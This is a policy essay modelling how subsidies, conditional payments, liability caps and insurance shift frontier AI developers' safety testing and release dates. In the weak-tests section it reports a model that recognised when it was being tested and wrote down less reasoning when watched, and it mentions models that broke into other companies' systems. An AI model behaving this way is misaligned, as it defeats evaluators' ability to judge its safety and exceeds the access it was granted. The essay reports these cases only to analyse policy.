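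In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues model a race in which a safe developer advances one step per round. An unsafe developer saves the cost of safety work and advances faster, but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, safe development is better for the group when the risk of a setback is above 33 percent, but developers settle on it only when the risk is above 78 percent.

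The researchers then add developers that reward safe rivals. A rewarding developer gives up $s_\alpha$ of its own speed to raise a safe rival's speed by $s_\beta$. When the prize is large, rewarding developers have the advantage over unsafe ones if the risk of a setback exceeds

$$1 - \frac{1+s_\beta-s_\alpha}{3s},$$

where $s$ is the speed of unsafe development. The reward helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 and the recipient gains 3, the minimum risk falls from 78 to 44 percent.

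In this case, two safe developers that reward each other advance 2.5 steps per round, so they would cover 100 steps in 40 rounds. Unsafe developers would need 67 rounds, and safe developers without rewards would need 100. The reward therefore makes development safer and faster, but this follows from defining the reward as extra speed, so it can't show that a cash grant would have the same effect.

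In the model, these rewards come from rival developers. A safe developer does best if it accepts help and gives none, so few developers keep offering rewards. A public grant would avoid this problem. A government could also support a safe developer whose rivals were all unsafe, while in the model that developer gets nothing. If public support raised its speed above 1.5, the developer would win the race outright.

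Han and colleagues find that punishing unsafe developers by slowing them down usually works at least as well as rewards when the group would benefit from more safety. Rewards work better when the risk is low or unknown, because strong punishment can then suppress fast development that was doing little harm, and rewards don't. The model fits a shared catastrophe less well because in it only the developer that took the risk suffers the setback.

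### Moving faster because it is safer

If a subsidy makes AI development safer, developers may respond by going faster, which would cancel out part of the safety gain. The cancelled part is called the risk offset.

Gan models an increase from 5 to 25 percent in the share of computing power that all three companies spend on safety. The companies respond by increasing capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of disaster falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. By Gan's formulas, the probability would have fallen to about 46 percent if research had stayed at 50 percent, so the extra research cancels roughly a quarter of the safety gain. The companies' development period shrinks from 18 months to just under 16.

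These companies have no computing power left for customers, since the 25 and 75 percent shares use all of it. They can do without customers because their payoffs don't include revenue earned during development. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less.

Gan also varies how much the companies learn from the same amount of safety research. This is closer to what a research grant might do, for example by paying for a better method that every developer could use. The development periods in the table come from Gan's formula.

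| Productivity of safety research | Share of computing power for capability research | Development period | Probability of disaster | Probability if research stayed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of baseline | 95% | 14.6 months | 89% | 86% |
| Baseline | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% | 75% |
| 125% of baseline | 61% | 16.9 months | 66% | 63% |
| 150% of baseline | 78% | 15.6 months | 59% | 51% |
| 200% of baseline | 95% | 14.6 months | 44% | 32% |

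In Gan's model, a racing company waits another month only if doing so lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Better safety research leaves less hazard for an extra month to remove, so the companies stop waiting sooner. Above the baseline, this faster racing offsets 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

But the first two rows show the opposite effect. When safety research is unproductive, the companies learn so little from a month of delay that they race at the highest speed the model allows. Raising productivity from 75 percent of the baseline to the baseline makes waiting worthwhile and lengthens the development period by more than three months. This resembles the example with the faster test, in which a first improvement led the rivals to wait and further improvements shortened the wait.

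Some of the offset would remain without a race. If one rule set the same research share for all three companies, a 25 percent increase in the productivity of safety research would raise the best share from 0.06 to 0.22 percent. The development period would fall from 69 months to about 58, and the probability of disaster would still fall from 5.8 to 4.9 percent. Supporters who want safe systems sooner might welcome this, while those who want more time would see the shorter development period as a drawback of the subsidy.

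Gan takes the extra safety work and the better technology as given and does not model who pays for them. The results therefore show how companies might respond after a subsidy had succeeded, but not whether a subsidy could lead them to do the work.

### Holding back because safety is catching up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that faster safety progress makes it easier for firms to hold back. Firms in this model can pause and restart, unlike those in the economists' earlier model, which stopped for good.

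Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from zero to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents how far safety research and public institutions have come, rises steadily at a fraction $g$ of full speed. If the leading firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. Above it, the firm risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the firm gets further ahead. Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by waiting for safety to catch up and then advancing at the speed of the threshold.

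A simple case shows why the threshold's speed matters. Suppose that both firms start level with the threshold and that any firm above it creates a constant hazard $\lambda$. If both firms' profits grow at rate $k$ when they race, pacing is worth more to them than racing when

$$\lambda > (1-g)k.$$

The right-hand side is the profit growth firms give up by slowing to the speed at which safety advances. With profit growth of 10 percent a year, a discount rate of 12 percent and a hazard of 6 percent, racing is worth 12.5 times a firm's current annual profit. Pacing is worth only 10 times that profit if safety advances at a fifth of full speed, but 14.3 times if it advances at half of full speed.

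A subsidy that raised $g$ from 0.2 to 0.5 could therefore make the firms prefer pacing to racing. They would then take six years to reach a capability level that they would have reached in three by racing. If another subsidy raised $g$ to 0.6, the firms would still pace themselves but would reach it in five years. As with faster tests, the first improvement can cause a delay that later improvements shorten.

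Even if both firms prefer that both pace themselves, they may still race, because each might gain by pulling ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the hazard is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between. Faster safety progress makes pacing stable in more cases and racing stable in fewer, but it never rules out racing altogether, even if safety can advance almost as fast as the firms. In the middle range, a subsidy might make pacing possible, but the firms could still race.

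The results differ from Gan's partly because the firms have different options. In Gan's model, a company chooses one research share for the whole development period. It can't pause until safety catches up, and its rivals can't respond if it speeds up later. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a rival may stop holding back if a firm pulls ahead, so both can benefit from an arrangement that includes slowing down.

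In Gan's model, safety research reduces the hazard by a proportion but never removes it, whereas Fudenberg and Koh assume a region with no danger. If a subsidy reduced the hazard above the threshold without moving the threshold, a form of risk offset would occur in their model too. In the simple case with $g$ at a half, reducing the hazard from 6 to 4 percent would raise the value of racing to 16.7 times the annual profit, while pacing would still be worth 14.3 times, so the firms would now prefer to race.

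The purpose of a research grant may therefore matter as much as its size. Research that makes accidents rarer while developers run ahead of safety gives them a reason to keep doing so, whereas research that helps safety catch up sooner gives them a reason to wait. One project could do both, and neither model includes a government that chooses between the two kinds of research.

Actual developers probably fall between these models. They can see when a rival releases a system and change their own plans, but they know much less about the systems it uses internally. Fudenberg and Koh consider systems that stay hidden until they are deployed, after a fixed lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Subsidised safety work would therefore be more likely to slow the race if developers could also see each other's internal progress.

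### Safety work without a later release

Extra safety work doesn't need to delay development if it uses computing power that would otherwise serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also by Li Gan, calculates how much a single regulated company could achieve this way. The model leaves out rivals' responses and instead requires that no capability arrive more than 12 months late.

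In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the development period. If the company spreads this loss evenly, it is enough to raise the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent of computing power. If the company does more of the safety work early, the probability of disaster falls from 75 to 51 percent, and every capability still arrives on its original date. Letting the company slow capability research as well would lower that probability by less than one more percentage point.

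Early safety work is more valuable because the knowledge it produces reduces every later hazard. Customers also lose less when computing power is diverted to safety early, because it is worth less to them before the models improve. By this reasoning, a grant would improve safety less if it arrived near the end of development than at the start.

The government could spare customers the loss by buying the extra computing power itself. At Anthropic's level of spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, 9.8 percent more capacity would have cost about $0.9 billion for six months, assuming the government paid the same price and could find the chips.

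Taking computing power for safety work from capability research can still cost less than taking it from customers, depending on how much of the freed capacity customers can use once development is complete. If customers end up with more than about 63.5 percent of all computing power, delaying completion is costly, and taking the power from them is cheaper. If they end up with less, the company should slow capability research too. A subsidy that covered the customers' losses would shift the choice towards keeping the schedule.

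The company in this model has no aims of its own and follows the prescribed allocation exactly. A company racing its competitors might accept the government's chips and then expand its capability research, as in Gan's other model. The grant would need a rule covering how the company used both its own chips and the government's, and somebody would have to check that the company followed it.

### Subsidies, audits and fines

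Governments can also increase safety work without paying for it. In Tsoy's model, accident fines, and audits that enforce a minimum level of safety, increase safety investment if they are strict enough. They also reduce profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive the AI provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but they need public money.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. If the government subsidises the firms that build products on a model, total safety work increases as long as those firms do some of it themselves. The model's provider may then do less, because its safety work saves those firms less money and it can't charge them as much for it. A grant to the provider avoids this problem when the provider does most of the safety work. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the firms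 that benefit.

Tsoy doesn't model release dates, but the effect on profits suggests that a subsidy that makes a release more profitable could bring it forward, because the developer would lose more by postponing it. A fine for releasing a flawed system makes an early release less attractive. In the example with two developers, a fine of 20 leads both to test for a year, as the extra reputational damage considered earlier did. The grant for the faster test also persuades both to test, but that test delays their releases by only three months.

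The comparison is less useful for the most dangerous systems. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. Fines also do little to deter a developer if the accident would destroy the company anyway, and auditors can enforce a standard only if somebody knows how to measure it.

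## Payments tied to a test or a release date

A grant or tax credit for safety work leaves the developer free to release whenever it likes. A government could instead pay only if the developer passes a test, waits until a set date or releases by a deadline. Such a payment affects the release date to the extent that its value depends on which date the developer chooses.

For the developer without rivals, releasing now is worth 34 and testing for a year first is worth 63.6. If the government gives it 10 whatever it does, the two values rise to 44 and 73.6, and it still tests first. The payment could matter if the developer were short of money or chips, because it could use the payment to build its next system sooner. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of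 AGI.

### Five payments in one example

Now suppose the government pays $S$ when the developer releases, whenever that is. A developer that tests first receives the money a year later, and only if the system turns out to be sound. It skips the test if

$$34 + S > \frac{0.7\,(100+S)}{1.1},$$

which requires a payment of about 81.5. The payment has to be this large because the developer can expect to collect most of its value anyway. Testing first costs it only 36 percent of the payment, through the year's delay and the chance that the system fails.

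With a deadline, a much smaller payment can make a developer skip the test. If the money is available only for releases this year, a developer that tests first loses all of it, so a payment of 29.6 is enough. Requiring the developer to repay the money if the system proves flawed raises the amount needed to cause an early release, to about 466 when there is no deadline.

The table also includes the case where a rival releases immediately and takes half of the market from a developer that waits. In that case, releasing now is worth 34 and testing first is worth 31.8.

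| Payment | Without a rival | When a rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the developer does | No effect | No effect |
| On release, at any time | Above 81.5, the developer skips the test | One more reason to skip the test |
| On release this year only | Above 29.6, the developer skips the test | An even stronger reason to skip it |
| For passing the test | Windfall | Above 3.4, the developer tests first |
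| For waiting a year | Windfall | Above 2.4, the developer tests first |

If the government paid the developer today for agreeing to test, about 2.2 would be enough. A payment at the end of the year has to be slightly larger because of discounting. A payment for passing has to be larger still, because the developer has a 30 percent chance of failing.

The payment for waiting doesn't require a test, but the developer would use the year to run one if the test cost less than about 33. Otherwise, it would release the same possibly flawed system a year later.

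A payment of 2.2 is too small to get both developers to test, because once one tests, the other can gain 5.4 by releasing first. Both test only if the government offers each of them more than 5.4. If it offered each of them 3, one would test and the other would release untested, so the first untested system would reach the public on the same day as before.

### Adding payments to a model of release dates

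The example has only two possible dates. Qi lets firms choose any date, with 70 percent of the market going to whichever releases first. Qi doesn't include subsidies, but they are easy to add. If each firm receives 0.1 on release, the first release comes at the time $t$ that solves

$$e^{-0.1t}\left[0.7(1-e^{-t})+0.1\right] = \max_{u>t}\; e^{-0.1u}\left[0.3(1-e^{-u})+0.1\right].$$

The left side is the value of releasing first, and the right side is the value of letting the rival release first and then choosing the best date $u$. The payment is large relative to the 0.21 that each firm earns in the race without it. The table shows how the payment's effect varies with the conditions.

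| Who receives 0.1 | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.38 | 2.40 |
| Any firm that releases | 0.35 | 2.11 |
| Any firm that releases by time 1 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Only the first firm to release | 0.19 | 2.40 |

A payment with no deadline barely changes when the first system is released, because the second firm will get the money too. If the payment has a deadline, the second firm cuts its development time by more than half to qualify. A prize for the first release makes winning the race more valuable and halves the time before the first system comes out.

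A payment for passing a test works in the other direction. Suppose a system can first pass at time 1, when its quality is 0.632, and that two firms releasing together split the market equally. A firm that jumps ahead just before time 1 gets 70 percent of the market instead of 50 percent but loses the payment. Both firms can therefore hold to the test date if the payment is at least

$$(0.7-0.5)\times 0.632 \approx 0.126.$$

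This payment to each firm is a fifth of the market's value at that time. It would be much smaller if releasing first mattered less. With a first-mover share of 55 percent, the minimum payment is about 0.03.

The payment of 0.126 works only if each firm expects the other to wait. A firm that expects its rival not to wait would rather release first, and the first release could then come at about 0.66, untested. That is still later than 0.38, because the payment makes it more attractive to release second with a tested system. Raising the payment to about 0.23 would solve the problem, because even a firm that distrusted its rival would then do better to release second and collect the payment.

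### A standard, a tax or a compulsory wait

Governments could also change the release date without a subsidy, and Qi compares several ways to do so. Welfare in the table is the discounted value of the systems to customers minus the discounted harm to outsiders. Qi calculates it as if both firms released on the same date, which probably makes the race look worse than it would be if the second firm waited to improve its system.

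| Policy | Release | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | −0.59 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Promises the firms can't break | 2.40 | 0.70 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.71 |
| Compulsory wait with a frozen model | 0.38 | −1.14 |

The standard does best because it directly forbids the early release that rivalry would otherwise cause. It requires firms to pass a test without paying them for it. They don't need the payment because each earns 0.36 under the standard, compared with 0.21 in the race, even though they release later. To get the same release date with a payment, the government would have to offer each firm about 0.19. Paying makes more sense when the government has no legal power to impose a standard.

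The standard for such a payment is difficult to write. Qi points out that the European Union has struggled to produce the technical standards for its AI Act, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may only cause delay. A payment for meeting such a standard would carry the same risk.

Qi's tax falls as quality rises, so a firm pays less if it develops its system for longer. At time 0.38 the harm is 0.46 and the system is worth only 0.32 to customers, so the tax would exceed what the firms could earn. But once firms have waited long enough to profit after tax, they still want to release first. The tax closes 54 percent of the gap in welfare but only about 18 percent of the gap in time.

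The promises work if a firm is penalized for breaking one. Qi does not specify the penalty. It could be a deposit that a firm loses if it releases early. The deposit would have to be at least 0.18 to hold both firms to 2.40. A government could use deposits instead of subsidies, so that the money would come from the firms.

Under Qi's compulsory wait, a firm has to announce that its model is finished, stop improving it and wait for a fixed period before release. Qi argues that firms would respond by announcing earlier, so that they could still release at 0.38. If the wait lasted half of that time, development would end at 0.19, and the quality of the released system would fall from 0.32 to about 0.17.

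However, Qi's own equations imply that the wait wouldn't change quality. It postpones both firms' income by the same period, which reduces both incomes by the same percentage and leaves the firms' choice unchanged. They would still announce at 0.38 and release at 0.57, and quality would stay at 0.32.

By Qi's account, the result holds only if development stops during the wait, competition is intense, and the benefit of being first begins with the announcement. If developers can keep improving the model, a wait raises quality. A review that keeps bad systems off the market could also be worth the delay. Qi's real-world example of a compulsory wait is China's rules for generative AI, which require a security assessment before launch, but Qi does not measure how they affected quality.

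Requiring the developer to freeze the model would be a mistake in a subsidy for waiting, because the developer could not fix any flaws it found. A payment based on the number of days since a model was "finished" would also encourage the developer to declare it finished early. It would be safer to tie the payment to a calendar date and let the work continue.

### What firms expect the government to do next

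A subsidy can affect release dates before it begins, and one meant to reward safe systems could delay a system that is already safe. Suppose a developer has a tested system worth 100 if released today, and the government announces a payment for releases from next year onwards. If a year's discounting costs the developer 10, it will wait if the payment exceeds 10. If it thinks the payment has only a 50 percent chance of becoming law, the promised amount has to exceed 20.

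Fear of losing a subsidy encourages a developer to release sooner. In the example without rivals, a developer that is sure the payment on release will still exist next year skips the test only if the payment reaches 81.5. That threshold falls to 43.5 if the developer sees a 50 percent chance of abolition, and to 29.6 if abolition is certain. The developer hurries because it could lose the subsidy by waiting, whereas uncertainty usually makes waiting more attractive.

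In *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, Hassett and Metcalf (1999) compare a tax policy that drifts continuously, like a share price, with one that changes in sudden jumps. Drift makes firms wait, as in the standard theory. With jumps, the chance of a change reduces the gain from delay, and firms can invest sooner as policy becomes more uncertain. Hassett and Metcalf argue in the 1994 version of the paper that jumps are more realistic, because tax rates tend to stay constant for years and then change a lot at once. In their simulations, more uncertainty reduces total investment when policy drifts and can increase it when policy jumps.

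A firm with a generous credit hurries to invest because the next change is likely to be a cut, whereas a firm with no credit has a reason to wait for one. Stokey's *Wait-and-See Investment Options Under Policy Uncertainty* models a single tax change whose outcome firms don't yet know. They stop investing until the tax is settled, then carry out the postponed projects in a temporary boom. If a legislature spent a year debating payments for AI releases, developers might similarly hold back finished systems and then release them close together.

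In later models of subsidy withdrawal in renewable energy, firms also choose how much to build. The risk of withdrawal can then make a firm invest sooner but on a smaller scale, because it prefers a small subsidised project to a larger unsubsidised one. An AI developer facing a deadline could similarly give a few outsiders limited access to its system, if that was enough to qualify. The terms of a payment for "release" therefore have to specify what kind of release qualifies.

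The date can also move when the government expects to get all its money back. Pennings (2000), in *Taxes and Stimuli of Investment under Uncertainty*, shows that a subsidy at the start, combined with a tax on later profits, makes firms invest at a lower threshold even if the expected net cost to the government is zero. Take a project that costs 100 and, under the threshold formula, goes ahead when its value reaches 200. Suppose that the government takes 10 percent of the value in later taxes and pays out the same expected amount at the start. The threshold $V$ then satisfies

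$$0.9\,V = 2\,(100 - 0.1\,V),$$

so the project goes ahead at about 182. The firm pays less now and shares its later gains, so it has less reason to wait for a higher value.

The firm might not agree to this scheme, because it was already investing at the best time for itself and the scheme lowers its value (*Tax, stimuli of investment and firm value*, 2011). In the paper's example, the loss is about 1 percent, so a voluntary scheme would need to include a small net subsidy. A grant to an AI developer in return for a share of later revenue would probably work in the same way and bring the release forward.

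### Problems in practice

#### The delay might never have been in doubt

A developer that was going to wait anyway has an incentive to say that it wasn't. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* raises the suspicion that a supposed safety pause could be a strategic retreat. If a government pays 6 to each of five developers and four would have waited without the money, it spends 30 to get one additional delay.

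Governments often ask firms to bid for subsidies to keep payments low. An auction for delaying releases would make them more likely to pay developers that already planned to wait, because those developers would submit the lowest bids. A payment for each month after the developer's own planned release date has a similar weakness, because it rewards the developer for announcing an implausibly early date.

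A single date for all developers is harder to manipulate, but it rewards slow developers who would have released after that date anyway. The government could also pay only developers with a close rival, since a developer without one would probably test even without the subsidy. These measures don't show what a developer would have done without the money, but they would exclude some of the clearest windfalls.

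#### The test might be weak

A payment for passing a safety test encourages safety only to the extent that the test can detect unsafe systems. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, GPT-6 Astra recognised around half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the system was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

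Weak tests also cost more to subsidise. Suppose the test in the example catches only half of the flawed systems, and a rival releases immediately. About 18 percent of the systems that pass would then be flawed. Because the developer would still release some flawed systems, testing first is worth 15.5 instead of 31.8, and the payment needed to persuade it to test rises from 2.2 to 18.5.

The test may also measure the wrong thing. Arbel notes that scores on many safety benchmarks closely follow a model's general capabilities. Paying for a high score on one of these would partly reward building a more capable model, the opposite of what someone who wanted a slower race would intend.

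Some of these problems can be partly fixed. The government could choose the testers and pay for the test whatever the result, so that neither the developer nor the testers would lose money by finding a flaw. It could also hold back part of the reward until the system had been in use for a year. When no good test exists, paying developers to delay release might be better than paying them to pass a test, provided researchers can use the time to study the system.

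#### Internal deployment could continue

A developer could accept money to postpone release and keep using the system to build the next one, so the race would continue inside the companies. The Institute for Progress worries that a growing gap between internal and public models could concentrate economic power or cyber capabilities in one company. A payment that delayed only the release could widen that gap.

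The payment could cover internal use as well, but outsiders can see very little of that use. The Institute for Progress points out that neither of the main state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its models broke into other companies' systems.

Better monitoring might help. A meter on a data centre's power supply can help show whether its chips are training a model or serving customers, because training tends to draw more power, with large coordinated peaks. An inspector could also rerun a small sample of the computations to check that they match what the developer reported. But a developer might disguise its training. The institute also estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on such monitoring methods. It proposes a competition in which teams would win prizes for breaking mock agreements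 without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one.

A rule that a data centre may serve customers but not train new models is fairly simple to check. The institute thinks a rule allowing only training that makes models safer might be impossible to verify even in principle, which is a problem for a subsidy that would pay for such training.

#### Foreign rivals wouldn't receive the money

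If a payment delays American releases but not Chinese ones, the United States could lose its lead. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argues that this is less likely than it seems. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't follow American work, for instance by training on the output of American models. If American companies held their models back for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from.

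This argument applies much better to delaying releases than to delaying development. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to use up part of the lead, though probably not all. The less Chinese developers depend on public American models, the less a delayed release would slow them. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data available for copying by 90 to 99 percent. If those defences last, a further delay would keep less data from Chinese developers.

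A Chinese developer with a slightly worse system could still win customers while its American rivals waited, and the payment would have to cover that loss too. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Probably no company would sign a contract to wait unless it included a similar exception.

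Arbel's tax credit for customers avoids part of the problem, because a foreign developer's American customers would receive the credit only if the developer earned the same safety certificate. The credit would have no such effect on sales in the rest of the world.

### Proposals to reward redirected research

No government appears to have offered a frontier developer money to delay a release. Current proposals would instead pay companies to do different work. An August 2026 report from the Institute for Progress goes furthest, recommending that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, sign contracts directly with frontier developers. The contracts could pay for computing power for alignment teams, better monitoring of models, or tools that let outsiders verify how a company uses its chips.

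A contract like this doesn't set a release date. As with other grants of computing power, it would slow development only if it also covered how the company used its own chips and researchers. A promise to move resources is also easy to abandon. Arbel recalls that OpenAI publicly committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a safety team, but the team ended up with 1 to 2 percent. With a conditional payment, the government could have withheld money when the share fell short, if it had been able to measure that share.

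Separately from these contracts, Fist and colleagues would offer incentives once AI research crossed a danger threshold. To prepare, CAISI would work with companies on guidelines that define the thresholds, such as an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. The guidelines would also include plans for moving researchers and chips to safer work or to customers while keeping the companies commercially viable. Fist and colleagues don't ask companies to commit to the guidelines now, and they set no amount or formula for the incentives.

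Moving chips from research to serving customers should cost a company less than leaving them idle, because the chips would still earn money. A payment would need to cover only the difference between that income and what the company expected to gain from faster research. This difference could still be very large for a company that hoped to win the race.

Paying companies after they cross a threshold would also reward them for crossing it. A developer that expected the payment might worry less about reaching the threshold, while a more cautious rival that stopped short would get nothing. This would conflict with the institute's principle that policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious companies. The government could instead offer the same payment to every frontier developer that accepted the limits, including those still below the threshold, but it would then be paying some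 of them to slow down research they couldn't yet do.

The sums under discussion are far too small for that. The institute recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, mostly to build its staff and expertise. In the middle case calculated earlier for Anthropic, that whole budget would cover the revenue lost in a little over two days of delay to a new model.

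## Limits on legal liability

A government that can't afford to pay frontier developers for testing or waiting could still change how much they expect to lose from a bad release by limiting their legal liability. This needs no budget, but it is still a subsidy. In a 2002 article for the Cato Institute, the economist Anthony Heyes compares it to a government offering to pay for his car insurance, which would help him financially whether or not he ever crashed.

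A liability cap mostly rewards early release. In the example without rivals, a flawed release costs the developer 120, but a developer that tests for a year never releases a flawed system, so a cap is worth nothing to it. A developer that releases immediately has a 30 percent chance of a flaw. If the law capped its loss at $K$, the cap would be worth $0.3(120-K)$. Testing first is normally better by 29.6, so the developer skips the test when

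$$0.3\,(120-K) > 29.6,$$

which means a cap below about 21. The payment limited to releases this year also had to exceed 29.6.

A liability cap of 60 would raise the value of releasing now to only 52, so the developer would still test. A cap of 15 would raise it to 65.5, and the developer would gain 1.9 by skipping the test, while the people its system might harm would lose 31.5 in expected compensation.

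These figures assume that the whole 120 is damages. In practice a developer would also lose customers and reputation, which no law can cap. A cap on damages could bring this release forward only if damages made up more than about 82 percent of the loss.

When two developers race, both already release without testing, so a liability cap can't make them release earlier. But a cap does make it more expensive to delay their releases by getting them to test. Without a cap, a payment of slightly more than 5.4 to each developer is enough to make both test. With a cap of 60, the payment has to exceed 23.4. If a government offered both the cap and the payments, part of what it paid would only offset the effect of the cap.

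A cap can also affect what happens after release. Once damage exceeds the cap, the developer isn't liable for any further damage. Heyes and Liston-Heyes argue in *Capping Environmental Liability* that this gives nuclear operators less reason to stop an accident from getting worse. An AI developer might similarly be slower to switch off a system that was still earning money.

### Developers that couldn't pay anyway

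A company can't pay more in damages than it owns. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986, and it partly caps what many firms would pay, even without legislation. If the developer in the example owned only 15, it would release immediately even under unlimited liability, and raising the damages from 120 to 1,200 wouldn't change its choice.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds that a company may expect the government to rescue it, which would limit its losses in much the same way.

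A cap on liability therefore gives little protection to a start-up that would go bankrupt paying damages well below the cap. It protects rich companies most, which have the most to lose in court and so the strongest legal reason to test. Anthropic's cash holdings of $131 billion would cover most accidents, but perhaps not the kind of disaster in the models of shared hazard.

### Protection in return for safety steps

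The effect of a safe harbour on the release date depends on how long firms take to qualify. Suppose that a developer can qualify in three months by publishing its safety procedures, and that this reduces its loss from a flawed release from 120 to 15. The paperwork finds no flaws. Without a rival, qualifying and then releasing is worth

$$\frac{70-0.3\times 15}{1.1^{0.25}} \approx 64.0,$$

slightly more than the 63.6 from a year of testing. The developer releases nine months sooner than it would have without the safe harbour.

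Without the limit on liability, two rivals would release immediately. With it, each does better to wait three months and qualify for protection, because releasing unprotected while the other waits is worth only 42.8. The same law has hastened one release and delayed these two without making any of the systems safer.

A limit on liability is more useful if developers must pass a test that finds flaws to qualify for it. With the weak test considered earlier, which catches half of the flawed systems, testing first was worth 15.5 to a developer whose rival released immediately. If passing the test also limited the developer's later loss to 15, testing first would be worth 29.8, and the payment needed to persuade it to test would fall from 18.5 to 4.2. The protection is valuable here because the test still lets flawed systems through. A developer with a perfect test would not need it, because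 it would release no flawed systems.

Firms also have a reason to stop at the required standard. Suppose this developer could run a second test that found half of the remaining flaws without delaying release any further. In the case without rivals, the second test would reduce its expected losses by 9 if it had no protection, but by only 1.1 if it had already qualified for protection. At a price of 5, the developer would buy the test only if it had no protection.

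The United States has run a safe harbour for anti-terrorism products since the SAFETY Act of 2002. A company can ask the Department of Homeland Security to review its product. Approval limits the company's liability after a terrorist attack to an amount of insurance that the department sets, and a higher level of approval also gives it a defence against most claims. Companies may sell their products without approval, but one that worries about lawsuits might delay its launch until the review ends. Another might develop a product only because the protection exists. A count of approved products can't separate these effects because it doesn't show when each company would otherwise have launched.

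### Insurance

Insurance can weaken the incentive to test, as a cap does, or strengthen it, depending on whether the insurer can tell if the developer has tested. If the insurer covers the developer's whole loss and charges the same premium whether or not the developer tests, the developer has no reason to wait. If the insurer can tell the difference, it will charge about 36 to cover an untested release and almost nothing to cover a tested one. If the law also required full cover, even the developer that owns only 15 would test first and release a year later.

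Government insurance that is free to the developer and has no conditions affects release timing in the same way as a liability cap. With insurance, however, taxpayers compensate the people harmed by the system.

The US nuclear industry has a mixture of these arrangements. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as Heyes described it in 2002, each reactor operator carried $200 million of insurance. If an accident cost more, the operators together had to contribute up to about $88 million for each of the country's 103 reactors. The law capped the industry's total liability at about $9.5 billion, although estimates of the damage from a serious accident ran into the hundreds of billions.

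Sharing losses in this way could make an AI race worse. If two developers each paid half of the other's losses, each would bear only half the harm from its own flaws, and skipping the test would become as attractive as it is under a cap of 60. Someone would need to check how carefully the pool's members worked.

Trout thinks an insurer could monitor developers, charge riskier ones more or refuse to cover them, and pay for safety research. But he also lists cases in which insurers charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged firms to comply only superficially. He therefore favours a single specialised insurer for frontier AI, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), that would cover a few large developers against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He expects this to require a legal mandate, which should stop each developer from using an insurer that it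 alone owns.

Under a strict enough insurance mandate, a developer would need its insurer's agreement before releasing a system. Trout's framework concerns how careful firms are and how much risky activity they undertake, so the effect on release dates is an inference from it. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although he states that it didn't fund the research.

### How much is a cap worth?

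Price-Anderson is the best-studied liability cap, but economists still don't know how large a subsidy it provides. The subsidy is what it would cost to insure damage above the legal limit. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) tried to infer this amount from insurance premiums. They combined premiums for the first $160 million of cover, which reflect the risk of smaller accidents, with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident. They then fitted a curve through both to estimate the probability of every level of damage.

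By one estimate, the original $560 million limit on liability for nuclear accidents gave a subsidy of about $60 million per reactor per year. The estimated subsidy fell to $21 million after Congress raised the limit to about $7 billion in 1988.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had wrongly assumed that the insurers paid only for accidents causing less than $160 million of damage in total. The insurers actually paid for the first $160 million of damage from any accident. Correcting this reduced the estimates to $13.3 million for the period before the change and $2.3 million for the period after it.

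Heyes later wrote that he didn't think his corrected number was any closer to the truth than the original. Both calculations are unreliable because they assume that the insurer knows how likely an accident is, which Heyes doubts. He thought the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Similar calculations for a Canadian reactor show how much the result depends on the assumed cost and probability of the worst accident. Heyes and Liston-Heyes report a subsidy of 0.67 million Canadian dollars a year if the worst accident costs $1 billion and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. If it costs $100 billion and is ten times as likely, the subsidy is 208 million. An insurer of frontier AI would have even less evidence for estimating these risks, because there is no long record of accidents and the product changes every few months.

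None of these figures measures whether the cap affected when anyone built a reactor, or whether they built one at all. The evidence on that is mostly testimony. Heyes and Liston-Heyes quote a vice-president of New Brunswick Power, who said in 1994 that Canada's cap had been a prerequisite for building the Point Lepreau station. He may have been right, but his company benefited from the cap.

### Products, patents and supply

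Other industries offer better evidence of how firms respond to liability, though the outcomes are different from release dates.

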